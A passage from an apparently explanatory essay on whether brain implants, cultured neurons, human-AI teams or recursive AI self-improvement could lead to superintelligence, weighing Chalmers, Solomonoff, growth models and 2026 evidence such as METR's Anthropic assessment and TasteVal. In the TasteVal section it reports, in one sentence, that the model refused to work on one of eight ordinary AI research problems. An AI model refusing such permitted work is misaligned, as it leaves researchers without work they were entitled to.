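| Implant, large vocabulary (2023) | 62 | 76% |
| Implant, 1,024-word vocabulary (2023) | 78 | – |
| Healthy person typing on a smartphone | 36 | – |
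| Advanced typist | 120 | – |
| Conversation | 160 | – |

Brain implants can also decode speech in other languages. Inside BCI's *Shanghai team uses a second, tone-reading brain implant to decode Mandarin speech* (2026) reports decoding about 110 characters a minute, with over 90% accuracy, for a woman with ALS.

### Why more electrodes may not mean faster thought

The number of neurons that researchers can record at once has grown exponentially, much like the number of transistors on a chip. Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording's 2011 survey of 56 studies found that it doubled every 7.4 years, a result reproduced in IEEE Solid-State Circuits Magazine (2019). Stevenson Lab's *Tracking Advances in Neural Recording*, which continues the count, gives a doubling time of about 7 years. *Accelerating progress in brain recording tech* (2021), a post on the neuroscience blog xcorr, argues that growth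 has sped up. It also cites a more cautious estimate than its own, a doubling every 4.5 to 5.6 years depending on the assumptions.

Even a doubling every 4.5 years is slow compared with AI chips, whose price-performance doubles every 1.7 years. Going from Harrell's 256 electrodes to one for each of the brain's 86 billion neurons would take 28 doublings, which is about 200 years if each doubling takes seven years and 127 years if each takes 4.5. An implant doesn't need to record every neuron, and a few hundred electrodes are already enough for speech. More electrodes make decoding more accurate, but they only speed up communication if the person has more to send.

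Zheng and Meister doubt that people do. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024), they estimate that human behavior carries about 10 bits of information per second. A bit is the information in one choice between two equally likely options. An advanced typist produces 120 words a minute, or two a second, and each word has about five characters. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist's rate is

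2 words/s × 5 characters/word × 1 bit/character = 10 bits/s

By the same count, conversation at 160 words a minute carries 13 bits per second, and Harrell's implant carries 4.7. He also controls a cursor with his brain, at 2.9 bits per second.

Slow fingers do not seem to explain the low rate. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solves it without looking. A cube has 4.3 × 10^19 arrangements, or about 2^65, so specifying one takes about 65 bits. One record holder memorized an arrangement in 5.5 seconds, a rate of 11.8 bits per second, with hardly any movement. The other activities Zheng and Meister list range from 5 bits per second for memorizing binary digits to between 30 and 50 for recognizing objects. By contrast, the light-sensitive cells of one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits per second.

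Elon Musk founded the implant company Neuralink partly because he thinks people have a "bandwidth problem" that a direct link to a computer would solve. Zheng and Meister predict that Musk's brain would communicate with the computer at about 10 bits per second, a rate that a telephone can already handle.

The estimate leaves out a lot of what brains do. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told Zimmer (2024) of *The New York Times* that counting the unconscious signals for standing and walking would give a far higher rate, though he accepted the estimate for conscious tasks. The implant company Paradromics put a number on this. Describing the positions of 14 groups of joints, with ten possible positions each, ten times a second takes

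14 × log2(10) × 10 ≈ 465 bits/s

This calculation treats every position as independent of the others and of the moment before, much as counting the keys on a keyboard ignores how predictable English is, so the true figure for posture must be lower. It still shows that the rate depends on which differences in behavior one counts.

The measurements may also miss thoughts that people never express. Jiang points out in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds* (2026) that all the measurements come from people using ordinary bodies, so a faster inner stream of plans or meanings could exist undetected. Jiang doubts that it runs orders of magnitude faster, since mammals' brains differ several thousandfold in volume yet have kept much the same rhythms. This may be because brains have to keep time with muscles. Even if an implant did tap such a stream, people consider many words they decide not to say, so confirming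 which thoughts to send would take time.

The rate at which a person produces bits does not measure intelligence. A mathematician may think for a year and write down a proof of a few thousand bits, and an implant that improved the thinking would be valuable even if the proof came out no faster. The 10-bit estimate is therefore much stronger evidence against superhuman communication than against superhuman thought.

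### Restoring a lost ability

No implant so far is evidence that hybrids can exceed normal human ability. Harrell's cortex still sends out the commands for speech, but his disease has damaged the path from there to his muscles, and the implant provides a new one. This method could at best match the speech of a healthy person. It currently reaches about a third of the normal rate, so a healthy person with the same implant would communicate faster by talking.

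Some of the skill also comes from the software. Khajehnejad and colleagues warn that decoders can rely so heavily on a language model that it overrides the evidence from the brain. The resulting sentence may be fluent but not what the user meant. If such a system ever produced superhuman answers, researchers would need careful experiments to tell how much the brain had contributed.

Sending information into the brain is harder than reading it out. Companies have put electrodes in the eyes of blind people to stimulate the cells behind the dead photoreceptors, but after decades of work every patient was still legally blind. Stimulation to improve memory has worked somewhat better. In 2018 Robert Hampson and colleagues recorded activity in the hippocampus, a region needed for forming memories, while epilepsy patients remembered pictures correctly. Stimulating the hippocampus with similar patterns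 improved their scores by about a third. But epilepsy often damages memory, so the patients may have recovered only part of what they had lost.

More ambitious proposals involve writing whole skills into the brain. Jiang argues that this can't work for physical skills such as playing the piano, because each pianist's brain activity fits their own hands, muscles and habits of correcting mistakes. He leaves open whether an implant could write in facts or abstract ideas.

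Surgeons have had little chance to test any of this in healthy people, because the risks of brain surgery are hard to justify for someone who doesn't need it. The lack of evidence for enhancement is therefore little reason to think it impossible, but it also means that forecasts of superhuman implant users aren't based on any trend in performance. In September 2026 Paradromics announced that the first user of its fully implanted device had chatted with her grandchildren by phone. Its chief executive, Matt Angle, called the device "the world's most sophisticated conduit between human intention and AI," but it would have to work better than a keyboard to enhance a healthy user.

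### Neurons in a dish

Researchers at the Australian company Cortical Labs, led by Brett Kagan, published the best-known experiment with cultured neurons in 2022. They grew about 800,000 human or mouse neurons on a chip covered with electrodes, called the system DishBrain, and connected it to a simplified version of the video game *Pong*:

1. The chip stimulated the culture at different places to indicate whether the ball was high or low, and at different rates to indicate how far away it was.
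2. The computer measured the activity in other parts of the culture and moved the paddle up or down accordingly.
3. If the paddle hit the ball, the culture received a brief, regular stimulus. If it missed, the culture received four seconds of random stimulation.

The design came from a theory that neurons act to make their surroundings more predictable. If the theory is right, cultures should learn to avoid the random stimulation by hitting the ball.

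Within about five minutes of play, the cultures began to hit the ball more times in a row. The researchers also ran the game with kidney cells, with no cells, and with neurons that received no information about the ball. They varied the feedback too, in one condition giving the culture no stimulation after a miss. Performance did not improve in the same way under any of these conditions. These controls make it hard to dismiss the result as an artifact of the electronics, but the effect was small, and most rallies still ended after a hit or two.

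The paper's title claimed that the neurons "exhibit sentience," by which Kagan and colleagues meant that the neurons respond to sensory input through adaptive internal processes. This definition does not require feelings. Neuroscientists led by Fuat Balcı objected in 2023 that the experiment did not justify words such as "sentience" and "intelligence." The criticism is fair, but it mostly does not affect the measurements. The theory behind the design is less secure. A culture might improve without predicting anything if random stimulation simply disrupts the activity that came before a miss, while activity that led to a hit survives and becomes more common.

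Several groups have since tried other tasks and other tissue, including organoids, which are small three-dimensional clumps of neural tissue grown from stem cells:

- In 2023 Feng Guo's group at Indiana University played a human brain organoid 240 recordings of eight men pronouncing Japanese vowels, converted into electrical pulses. A simple program read its responses to identify the speaker. Accuracy rose from 51% to 78% in two days, but a drug that blocks changes at synapses prevented the improvement.
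- Ash Robbins and colleagues in California trained mouse organoids to balance a simulated pole on a moving cart, in work they published in 2026. When an algorithm chose the training signals based on past results, the organoids did well in nearly half of the training cycles, compared with fewer than 5% when the signals were random. They lost the skill after a 45-minute rest.
- Cortical Labs began selling a computer called the CL1 in 2025, which costs about $35,000 and keeps its neurons alive for up to six months. In early 2026 a CL1 with about 200,000 neurons played the shooting game *Doom* better than chance but far worse than a good human player. Part of the control software learned too, so it is unclear how much of the skill was in the cells.

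DishBrain had about as many neurons as a honeybee, which can find its way home over several kilometers and tell other bees where the food is. The human brain has about 100,000 times as many. The bee's abilities suggest that DishBrain lacks organization as well as neurons, since evolution has arranged a bee's neurons into circuits with particular jobs. Cultures would also be hard to enlarge. Organoids usually have no blood vessels, so the cells in the middle run short of oxygen once the clump is more than a few millimeters wide.

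Supporters of these devices mainly cite the brain's energy efficiency. In 2023 Lena Smirnova, Thomas Hartung and colleagues, who coined the term "organoid intelligence," compared the brain, which uses 20 watts, with Frontier, a supercomputer that uses 21 million watts and that they estimated to be roughly as fast. The resulting millionfold advantage in efficiency depends on the brain performing about 10^18 operations per second. If it performs 10^15, Carlsmith's central estimate, it does only about 36 times as many operations per joule as an H100.

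A culture also needs pumps, heating and electronics. At the brain's power use per neuron, the neurons in a CL1 would use well under a thousandth of a watt, but the whole machine uses about 30 watts. If its 800,000 neurons do their proportional share of the brain's 10^15 operations per second, they perform about 10^10. An H100 performs 4 × 10^13 operations per second for every 30 watts it uses, which makes it more than 4,000 times as efficient as the CL1. Larger cultures would spread the overhead across more neurons and might achieve the 36-fold advantage. But that would reduce only running costs, and electricity is about a tenth of what an H100 costs.

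### People working with AI

Anyone can work with an AI without surgery, and researchers have tested this kind of partnership in many controlled experiments. In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 of them. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but about a quarter of a standard deviation worse than the better of the two partners working alone. The combination tended to outperform the better partner when that was the person, but not when it was the AI.

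Two of the experiments show how this happens. In one, people classified pictures of birds with 81% accuracy and the AI managed 73%, but together they reached 90%. In the other, people spotted fake hotel reviews 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the pair 69%. If the partners' mistakes were independent, at least one of them would be right in

1 − 0.19 × 0.27 ≈ 95% of the bird pictures

and in 88% of the reviews. People who knew birds well could apparently tell when to trust the AI, while people who were nearly guessing about the reviews could not.

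As AI improves, a person can add less to it. If an AI is right 99% of the time, even a person who always knew when to overrule it could raise its accuracy by only one percentage point, and a few wrong corrections would cancel that gain. In 2005, two amateurs with three computers won a chess tournament open to any mix of people and machines, beating grandmasters who also had computers. Chess programs have since become so strong that a human partner rarely improves their play.

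Medical studies show a similar pattern. In a 2024 trial by Ethan Goh and colleagues, doctors scored 76% on difficult cases with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored about 90%. Selin Everett and colleagues (2025) designed a system in which the doctor and the AI first gave separate opinions and the AI then compared them. This raised doctors' scores from 75% to as much as 85%, but the AI alone again scored 90%. In a study by Andrew Bean and colleagues that appeared in 2026, language models alone identified a relevant condition in 95% of test cases, but members of the public using the same models did so in fewer than 35%, no better than people without them. Those using the models often left out important details or ignored a correct suggestion.

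These studies used models that are now old and short tasks with answers that researchers could score. On long projects, people also choose the goal, supply information the AI lacks and take responsibility for the result. The pair may well beat the AI alone on such projects, but controlled evidence is scarce. For tasks that an AI does better than the best human, current evidence suggests that adding a person usually makes the result worse, so the pair would fail the second part of the standard for a superhuman hybrid.

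### Room for new kinds of mind

Solé, Seoane and colleagues (2026) are more hopeful about hybrids. In *Cognition spaces*, they place living, artificial and hybrid systems on three-dimensional charts, with axes such as computational complexity and agency, and find that the systems form clusters with large empty regions between them. Artificial systems, for example, have high computational complexity but low agency, which the researchers define as how much a system's own actions affect its survival. They suggest that hybrids may be the best way to fill the gaps.

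The charts are useful for comparing systems that people seldom discuss together, but they can't show that the empty regions contain superhuman minds. The axes have no units, and the researchers placed the systems by judgment. They also say that some gaps reflect physical limits or accidents of evolution. A system with more agency, in their sense, would be better at keeping itself alive but not necessarily more intelligent, since even bacteria have agency by this definition.

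One formerly empty region of the map now contains machines that can hold rich, flexible conversations with people. Solé and colleagues credit this to large language models, which did not require joining neurons to electronics. They put the tightest combinations of people and machines, such as future implants, in a separate class of "integrated" hybrids, which they consider both the most scalable and the most fragile. A person too attached to an AI that always agrees may stop correcting its errors, and the close link would then make delusions worse. The researchers find that robots controlled by cultured neurons are limited by the fragility of the tissue and the difficulty of scaling it up.

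### How far a biological core limits a hybrid

Chalmers thought that slow neurons and the brain's architecture would make enhancement "at best a first stage." The limit from speed is easy to make exact. Suppose a brain does a share b of the work in a task, measured by the time it takes, and electronics speed up the rest by a factor of k. The whole task then goes faster by a factor of

1 / (b + (1 − b)/k)

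If the brain does a tenth of the work and machines do the rest a thousand times faster, the combined system is 9.9 times as fast as the brain alone. Infinitely fast machines would raise that only to 10 times. Reaching 100 times would require cutting the brain's share to a hundredth of the work.

Neurons seldom fire more than a few hundred times a second, while a chip like the H100 completes more than a billion steps a second. The brain makes up for much of this difference in total processing power by using billions of neurons at once. But Zheng and Meister point out that conscious thought appears to follow one line at a time. Even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one after another. A person who assigned a thousand lines of thought to a thousand AI systems would still have to read their reports one at a time.

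Architecture limits implants and cultures differently. An implant has to work with the brain's evolved structure, which surgeons can't rearrange. A culture could in principle have any structure, including one no animal has, although nobody yet knows how to build a useful one. Unlike software, neither can be copied. Once developers have trained an AI, they can run a million copies, but a trained culture dies within months and its replacement has to start learning again.

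These limits matter mainly for reaching superintelligence. An already exceptional person might need only a modest gain in memory or concentration to become superhuman, and under the formula a hybrid could work ten times faster with the person still doing a real part of the work.

Chalmers called hybrids a first stage, but machines may exceed human ability on their own before hybrids do. In chess, a computer beat the world champion in 1997, before the first tournaments for teams of people and machines. In medical diagnosis, AI alone already did better than people working with AI by the time researchers began to test such partnerships. Still, when Chalmers wrote in 2010, it was reasonable to think that implants or close teamwork with machines might come first.

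## From human level to beyond it

Neither brain comparisons nor evolution explain why machines should go past the human level once they reach it. Chalmers addressed this gap with two premises. His extension premise leads from human-level AI to a superhuman system, and his amplification premise leads from there to superintelligence. He allowed decades for each step, though he thought years would also be a reasonable guess.

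### Pushing on the same method

Chalmers called a method of producing AI "extendible" if people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. His argument for the extension premise has three steps:

1. If people produce human-level AI, they will do so by an extendible method.
2. Soon afterwards, they will be able to extend the method.
3. Extending it will yield a system more intelligent than any human.

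Reproduction, the usual way of producing human-level intelligence, is not obviously extendible to greater intelligence, since getting better at conceiving children doesn't make them cleverer. Brain emulation has a similar problem, because a more faithful copy of a brain is not more intelligent. But emulated researchers could run on fast hardware or in large groups, and people could study and modify them. Chalmers therefore expected that even a method that can't be extended would soon lead to one that can.

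Progress since GPT-3 has shown that training neural networks is extendible. The last step is the doubtful one, though Chalmers thought it followed from the definition of "extendible". A system that improves on an average person need not surpass the best person. Chess programs could beat amateurs by the late 1960s but took about thirty more years to beat the world champion. Progress in mathematics was much faster. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026) quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who notes that a 2023 model couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers. Three years later, AI solved a Millennium Prize problem.

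Some critics suspect that intelligence has a ceiling near the human level. Chalmers replied that it would be surprising if evolution had just reached the upper limit. Chess programs show that at least one skill has no such ceiling. The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that no method can be extended without limit. In a later reply to critics, Chalmers pointed out that this premise needs only a small extension.

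An AI trained on human writing may run out of things to learn. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) lists training data among the possible limits, along with the lack of an automatic way to score answers in many fields. Where a computer can check answers, as in much of mathematics and programming, developers can let an AI practice on problems without giving it human solutions. In other fields, progress may well stall near the level of the people who wrote the data.

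### Good's chain of designers

Good argued that an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people can, that the new machine could design a still better one, and that the result would be an "intelligence explosion".

Chalmers made the chain explicit. Suppose that each system designs a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, and that superintelligence means 100 times human intelligence. The number of generations needed is

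log 100 / log 1.1 ≈ 48.3

so the 49th generation would be superintelligent. This requires what Chalmers called a proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He regarded this as the most crucial assumption in the argument and described a way it could fail. A 10% gain might make possible only a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on:

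1.10 × 1.05 × 1.025 × 1.0125 × … ≈ 1.21

No system in the chain would exceed the original designer's intelligence by more than about 21%, however long the chain went on. If that designer were the most intelligent human, the chain would produce superhuman systems but fall far short of superintelligence.

Gains that shrink more slowly can add up without limit and still be almost as useless. Suppose they are 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on, with each gain equal to 10% divided by the generation's number. Doubling intelligence would then take about 620 generations, and multiplying it by 100 would take about 6 × 10^19. The first two gains are the same as in Chalmers's example, so an observer could not tell early on which series the gains were following.

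McDermott thought shrinking gains made the argument unsound. Chalmers replied that he had defined each step in the chain to have a fixed minimum size. That answers the logical complaint, but it leaves open whether such a chain can exist. As evidence that it can, he compared Alan Turing with an average person. A fairly small difference in ability was apparently enough to separate someone who designed a computer from someone who designed nothing important. But Turing worked when most of the basic ideas in computing were still undiscovered, so we can infer little from his example about how much would be left for the fortieth generation of designers to do.

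It is also unclear what "10% more intelligent" means. Chess ratings are the logarithm of a player's odds of winning. Chess programs have gained rating points at a roughly steady rate, so their progress looks linear in ratings and exponential in odds. Chalmers acknowledged that his argument would fail on some scales of intelligence and restricted it to scales that fit our intuitive judgments.

### Solomonoff's halving intervals

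A speed explosion doesn't require any gain in intelligence. The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff described one in 1985. Suppose that researchers need two years of work to double the speed of computers. Once AI systems do the research, each doubling also makes the researchers twice as fast, so the next one takes half as long:

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2 / (1 − ½) = 4 years

After four years, computers would be infinitely fast. Chalmers noted that if every new machine were also 10% more intelligent than its designer, intelligence would become infinite at the same moment.

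The series assumes that every part of the cycle speeds up with the computers. For the 21st doubling, the AI researchers would have a minute to design a new chip, manufacture it and move themselves onto it. TSMC now needs five to seven years to bring a new process into high-volume production. Even a much shorter delay changes the result completely. In the table below, the first doubling always takes two years, but part of that time is a fixed delay for construction and physical experiments, which faster thinking can't shorten.

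| Fixed delay in each cycle | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|
| None | 4.0 years |
| 1 month | 4.7 years |
| 6 months | 8.0 years |
| 1 year | 12 years |
| 2 years | 20 years |

After a few doublings, the delay takes up almost all of each cycle. Growth then becomes an ordinary exponential, and with a six-month delay, speed doubles every six months.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* proves a general version of this. Growth can become infinite in a finite time only if the cycles shorten so quickly that infinitely many of them fit into that time. Cycles of 1, ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on of a year would all fit into two years, whereas the total length of cycles of 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on grows without limit. Since no real cycle can shrink to nothing, the paper considers it more plausible that progress speeds up as AI takes over the research, settles into a fast but steady exponential, and finally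 levels off.

Physical limits would also end the series. Ordinary chips have room for only about eight more doublings in energy efficiency, for example. But a speed explosion that stopped after eight doublings would still let AI researchers do a year's work in a day and a half.

Software is a more promising place for a feedback loop, because nobody has to build a factory to improve an algorithm. Economists model this case with an equation for the efficiency of AI software, A, when the amount of computing hardware stays constant:

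dA/dt = k × A^(1 + λ − β)

The left side is the rate at which A grows, and k is a constant. More efficient software lets the same hardware run more AI researchers. The exponent λ measures how much those extra researchers help, and is below 1 if they duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If λ is greater than β, growth is faster than exponential, and in this simplified model A becomes infinite in a finite time. If β is greater, the yearly percentage growth falls as the software improves. Much of the disagreement about an intelligence explosion is about which exponent is larger.

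### The case that progress will slow

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher Thorstad (2024) accepted for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence, but disputed the assumptions about growth after that. In Bostrom's 2014 model, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, is a thousand times greater after 17.9 months, and becomes infinite at 18 months. Thorstad argued that such extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, since rapid growth often levels off. He cited a 1960 model in which the world's population became infinite in 2026.

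Thorstad also argued that good ideas become harder to find, and compared research to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish are caught first. US regulators approved over forty new drugs for every billion dollars of research in the 1950s, after adjusting for inflation, but fewer than one in the 2000s. He also cited the falling productivity of chip research.

The chip example is weaker than it looks. Each doubling of chip density needed only about 14% more research than the one before. In Solomonoff's model, the AI researchers become 100% faster with each doubling, so each one takes 1.14/2, or 0.57, as long as the last:

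2 / (1 − 0.57) ≈ 4.7 years

Ideas that get harder at this rate would delay the explosion by only eight months. Chip research never exploded because human researchers didn't become twice as fast whenever their chips did. Drug research supports Thorstad better, since its productivity fell more than fortyfold in about fifty years. Settling the matter requires knowing how quickly ideas get harder in AI research itself.

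The computer scientist Toby Walsh's 2017 essay *The Singularity May Never Be Near* collects several objections. One is that thinking faster is not the same as being more intelligent, since a dog that thought much faster would still be unlikely to play chess. This is a good objection to an intelligence explosion driven by speed alone that starts from a weak system, but a fast copy of an excellent researcher would get a great deal done. Walsh also distinguishes being good at a task from being good at getting better at it. People have become very knowledgeable without learning to raise their own basic intelligence much. AI systems are in a better position because their designers can inspect, change and retrain them, though this doesn't guarantee that each change will make the next one easier.

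Walsh also argues from the theory of computation. For some problems, the work doubles with every item added, so a computer a thousand times as fast can handle only ten more items in the same time. That limit applies to superintelligent machines as well as to people. But most useful work doesn't require exact solutions to the hardest cases of such problems, and people's approximate solutions are probably far from the best possible.

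The writer Naam (2026) made the most quantitative of these objections in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* AI already helps to improve AI, he wrote in September, but the feedback would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times as strong to sustain itself. If self-sustaining means that each improvement leads to another of the same size, then each one now leads to another only a tenth to a fifth as large. The gains would form a series like Chalmers's, and all the later ones together would add 11% to 25% to the first.

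Naam's reasons, as Smith summarizes them, were that AI could automate only short pieces of research, that each increase in ability added less speed than the last, and that keeping up the pace took exponentially more money and computing. Naam also saw no sign yet that progress was accelerating. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (Naam, 2026), he doubted that running large numbers of agents in parallel would help as much as many people expect, which amounts to claiming that λ is low.

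### Measuring AI that does AI research

Six weeks after Naam's first essay, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) contradicted the claim that progress was not accelerating. After an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic, METR estimated that the company's models had been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, measured by Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's capabilities index. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change, and guessed that AI's help with the research accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

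The estimate is uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how one analyzes the tests, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Many of the tests have clear right answers. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check the 80% figure.

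If the doubling is real, AI must be speeding up the researchers themselves by much more. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked out roughly how much:

- Research improves the algorithms, while training compute grows at its old rate. To double overall progress, algorithms have to improve two to three times as fast as before.
- Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If labor and experiments matter equally, improving algorithms two to three times as fast takes the square of that in labor, or four to nine times as much.
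- Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises the figure to perhaps ten.

Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about twelvefold. A tenfold gain in labor has therefore produced only a twofold gain in progress, which gives Naam some support. But Cotra also calculated that, if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. We can't tell from the report whether it will compound. AI could double the pace of research once and then raise it no further, and even keeping that pace would take steadily more help from AI as the ideas got harder. METR found no obvious bottleneck, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adds that METR saw no strong diminishing returns. Smith reports that the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas reached a less dramatic conclusion from public data, which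 is that progress has sped up but each unit of it costs more than the last.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) directly compares models with human experts on how well they choose experiments and interpret the results. Both worked on eight open-ended AI research problems, such as choosing training data, and described the experiments they wanted. To keep programming skill out of the comparison, the same coding agent ran everyone's experiments, on one H100 for up to 40 hours.

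On average, Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental computing 2.3 times as efficiently as the best expert attempt on each problem (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the cost. The average covers seven problems because the model refused to work on the eighth, and the model may not have beaten the experts on all seven. There were 24 experts, about three per problem, so each comparison is with the best of only a few specialists.

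Jaffe and Sherburn found that progress is accelerating on one measure but not on another. The models' efficiency, meaning how soon they reach a good result, has doubled every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. The quality of their final results, relative to the experts', has doubled every 14.6 months throughout. The problems also gave quick, clear feedback, which many research questions don't. In what they called a naive substitution, Jaffe and Sherburn put the faster trend into an existing forecasting model, which moved its median date for superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028.

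Models do worse when nobody can score the outcome. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers had preferred. Claude Fable 5 chose correctly 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for human researchers. Choosing which problems deserve attention is a large part of research, but TasteVal didn't test it because the problems were fixed in advance. Better tests will be hard to make, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

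Patel expects the gap to close because he thinks AI research, like mathematics, has results that a computer can check and many overlooked combinations of known ideas. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he repeats his forecast of superintelligence by 2030 but agrees with skeptics that today's models lack some basic ability to learn on the job. The comparison with mathematics is only partly convincing, because checking a proof takes almost no computing power, while finding out whether an idea improves a large model can take an expensive training run.

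Progress could be very fast even if it fell well short of an explosion. If AI made research ten times as fast and the gain never compounded, a decade of ordinary progress would take a year. Chalmers thought the most likely obstacle to an explosion was that people, or the AI systems themselves, would decide not to build the next generation. When he raised this possibility with cadets and staff at the US military academy at West Point, they agreed that the government would not prevent such research, because a foreign power might then do it first.

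### AI and people, field by field

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, had gone unproven since 1859. The proof shows that AI can now contribute at the highest level of mathematics, though not what Claude would have done alone, because Alpöge guided the approach for much of the way.

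The same month, Anthropic published results on the Remote Labor Index in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. The index gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. Claude Fable 5.2 met that standard on 41.3% of the projects. Opus 5.5, which had outperformed experts at designing experiments, met it on about 21%. The best agent had scored 2.5% when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025.

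| Task | AI | People |
|---|---|---|
| Proving the Riemann hypothesis | Claude, with a mathematician's guidance | No proof in 167 years |
| Designing AI experiments | 2.3 times as efficient on average | Best expert attempt on each problem |
| Predicting which research proposal experts prefer | 60% correct | 77% correct |
| Freelance projects | 41.3% as good or better | A professional's own work |

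Human experience is a poor guide to this pattern, because a person who could help prove the Riemann hypothesis could probably do most ordinary freelance jobs. Mathematics has clear goals and answers that a computer can check. A freelance project often depends on what a client wants but hasn't fully described, which makes it harder to generate thousands of scored practice rounds.

### Doing without a single threshold

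Chalmers anticipated the objection that there is no single quantity called intelligence, and he restated the argument in terms of particular abilities. It then requires three things:

1. Some ability is self-amplifying, which means that systems with more of it are proportionately better at creating systems that have it.
2. People can create a system that has more of this ability than they do.
3. Other abilities that people care about rise along with it.

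He suggested programming as the self-amplifying ability, and AI research is an even more natural choice. The third condition can be quite weak. If research ability had to rise a thousandfold to raise some other ability a hundredfold, then at 10% growth per generation the process would take 73 generations instead of 49. The link between the two abilities can also be indirect. Being good at designing minds may have little to do with being happy, but a good designer might still be able to create happy systems.

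Present systems partly meet the second condition, because Opus 5.5 already designs some kinds of experiments better than experts. The third has some support, since scores on freelance work rose sharply in the same year as scores in mathematics. But the first, the proportionality thesis, is still unproven. Some skills might also lag during an explosion in research ability. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives the example of METR's measure of the length of tasks AI can complete. That number could go to infinity if a system became perfectly reliable at routine computer work, even if it still lacked creativity or learned slowly from new examples.

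In this version of the argument, nothing special has to happen at the human level. Chalmers noted that the process could even begin with a system well below human intelligence overall, if it could improve itself or design better successors. The term "human level" is useful for comparing a machine with people at one task, but it describes present AI systems poorly as a whole because their abilities are so uneven, and it may never fit well. If progress stays this uneven, the first AI to match professionals at every kind of freelance work will already be far better than any human at mathematics.
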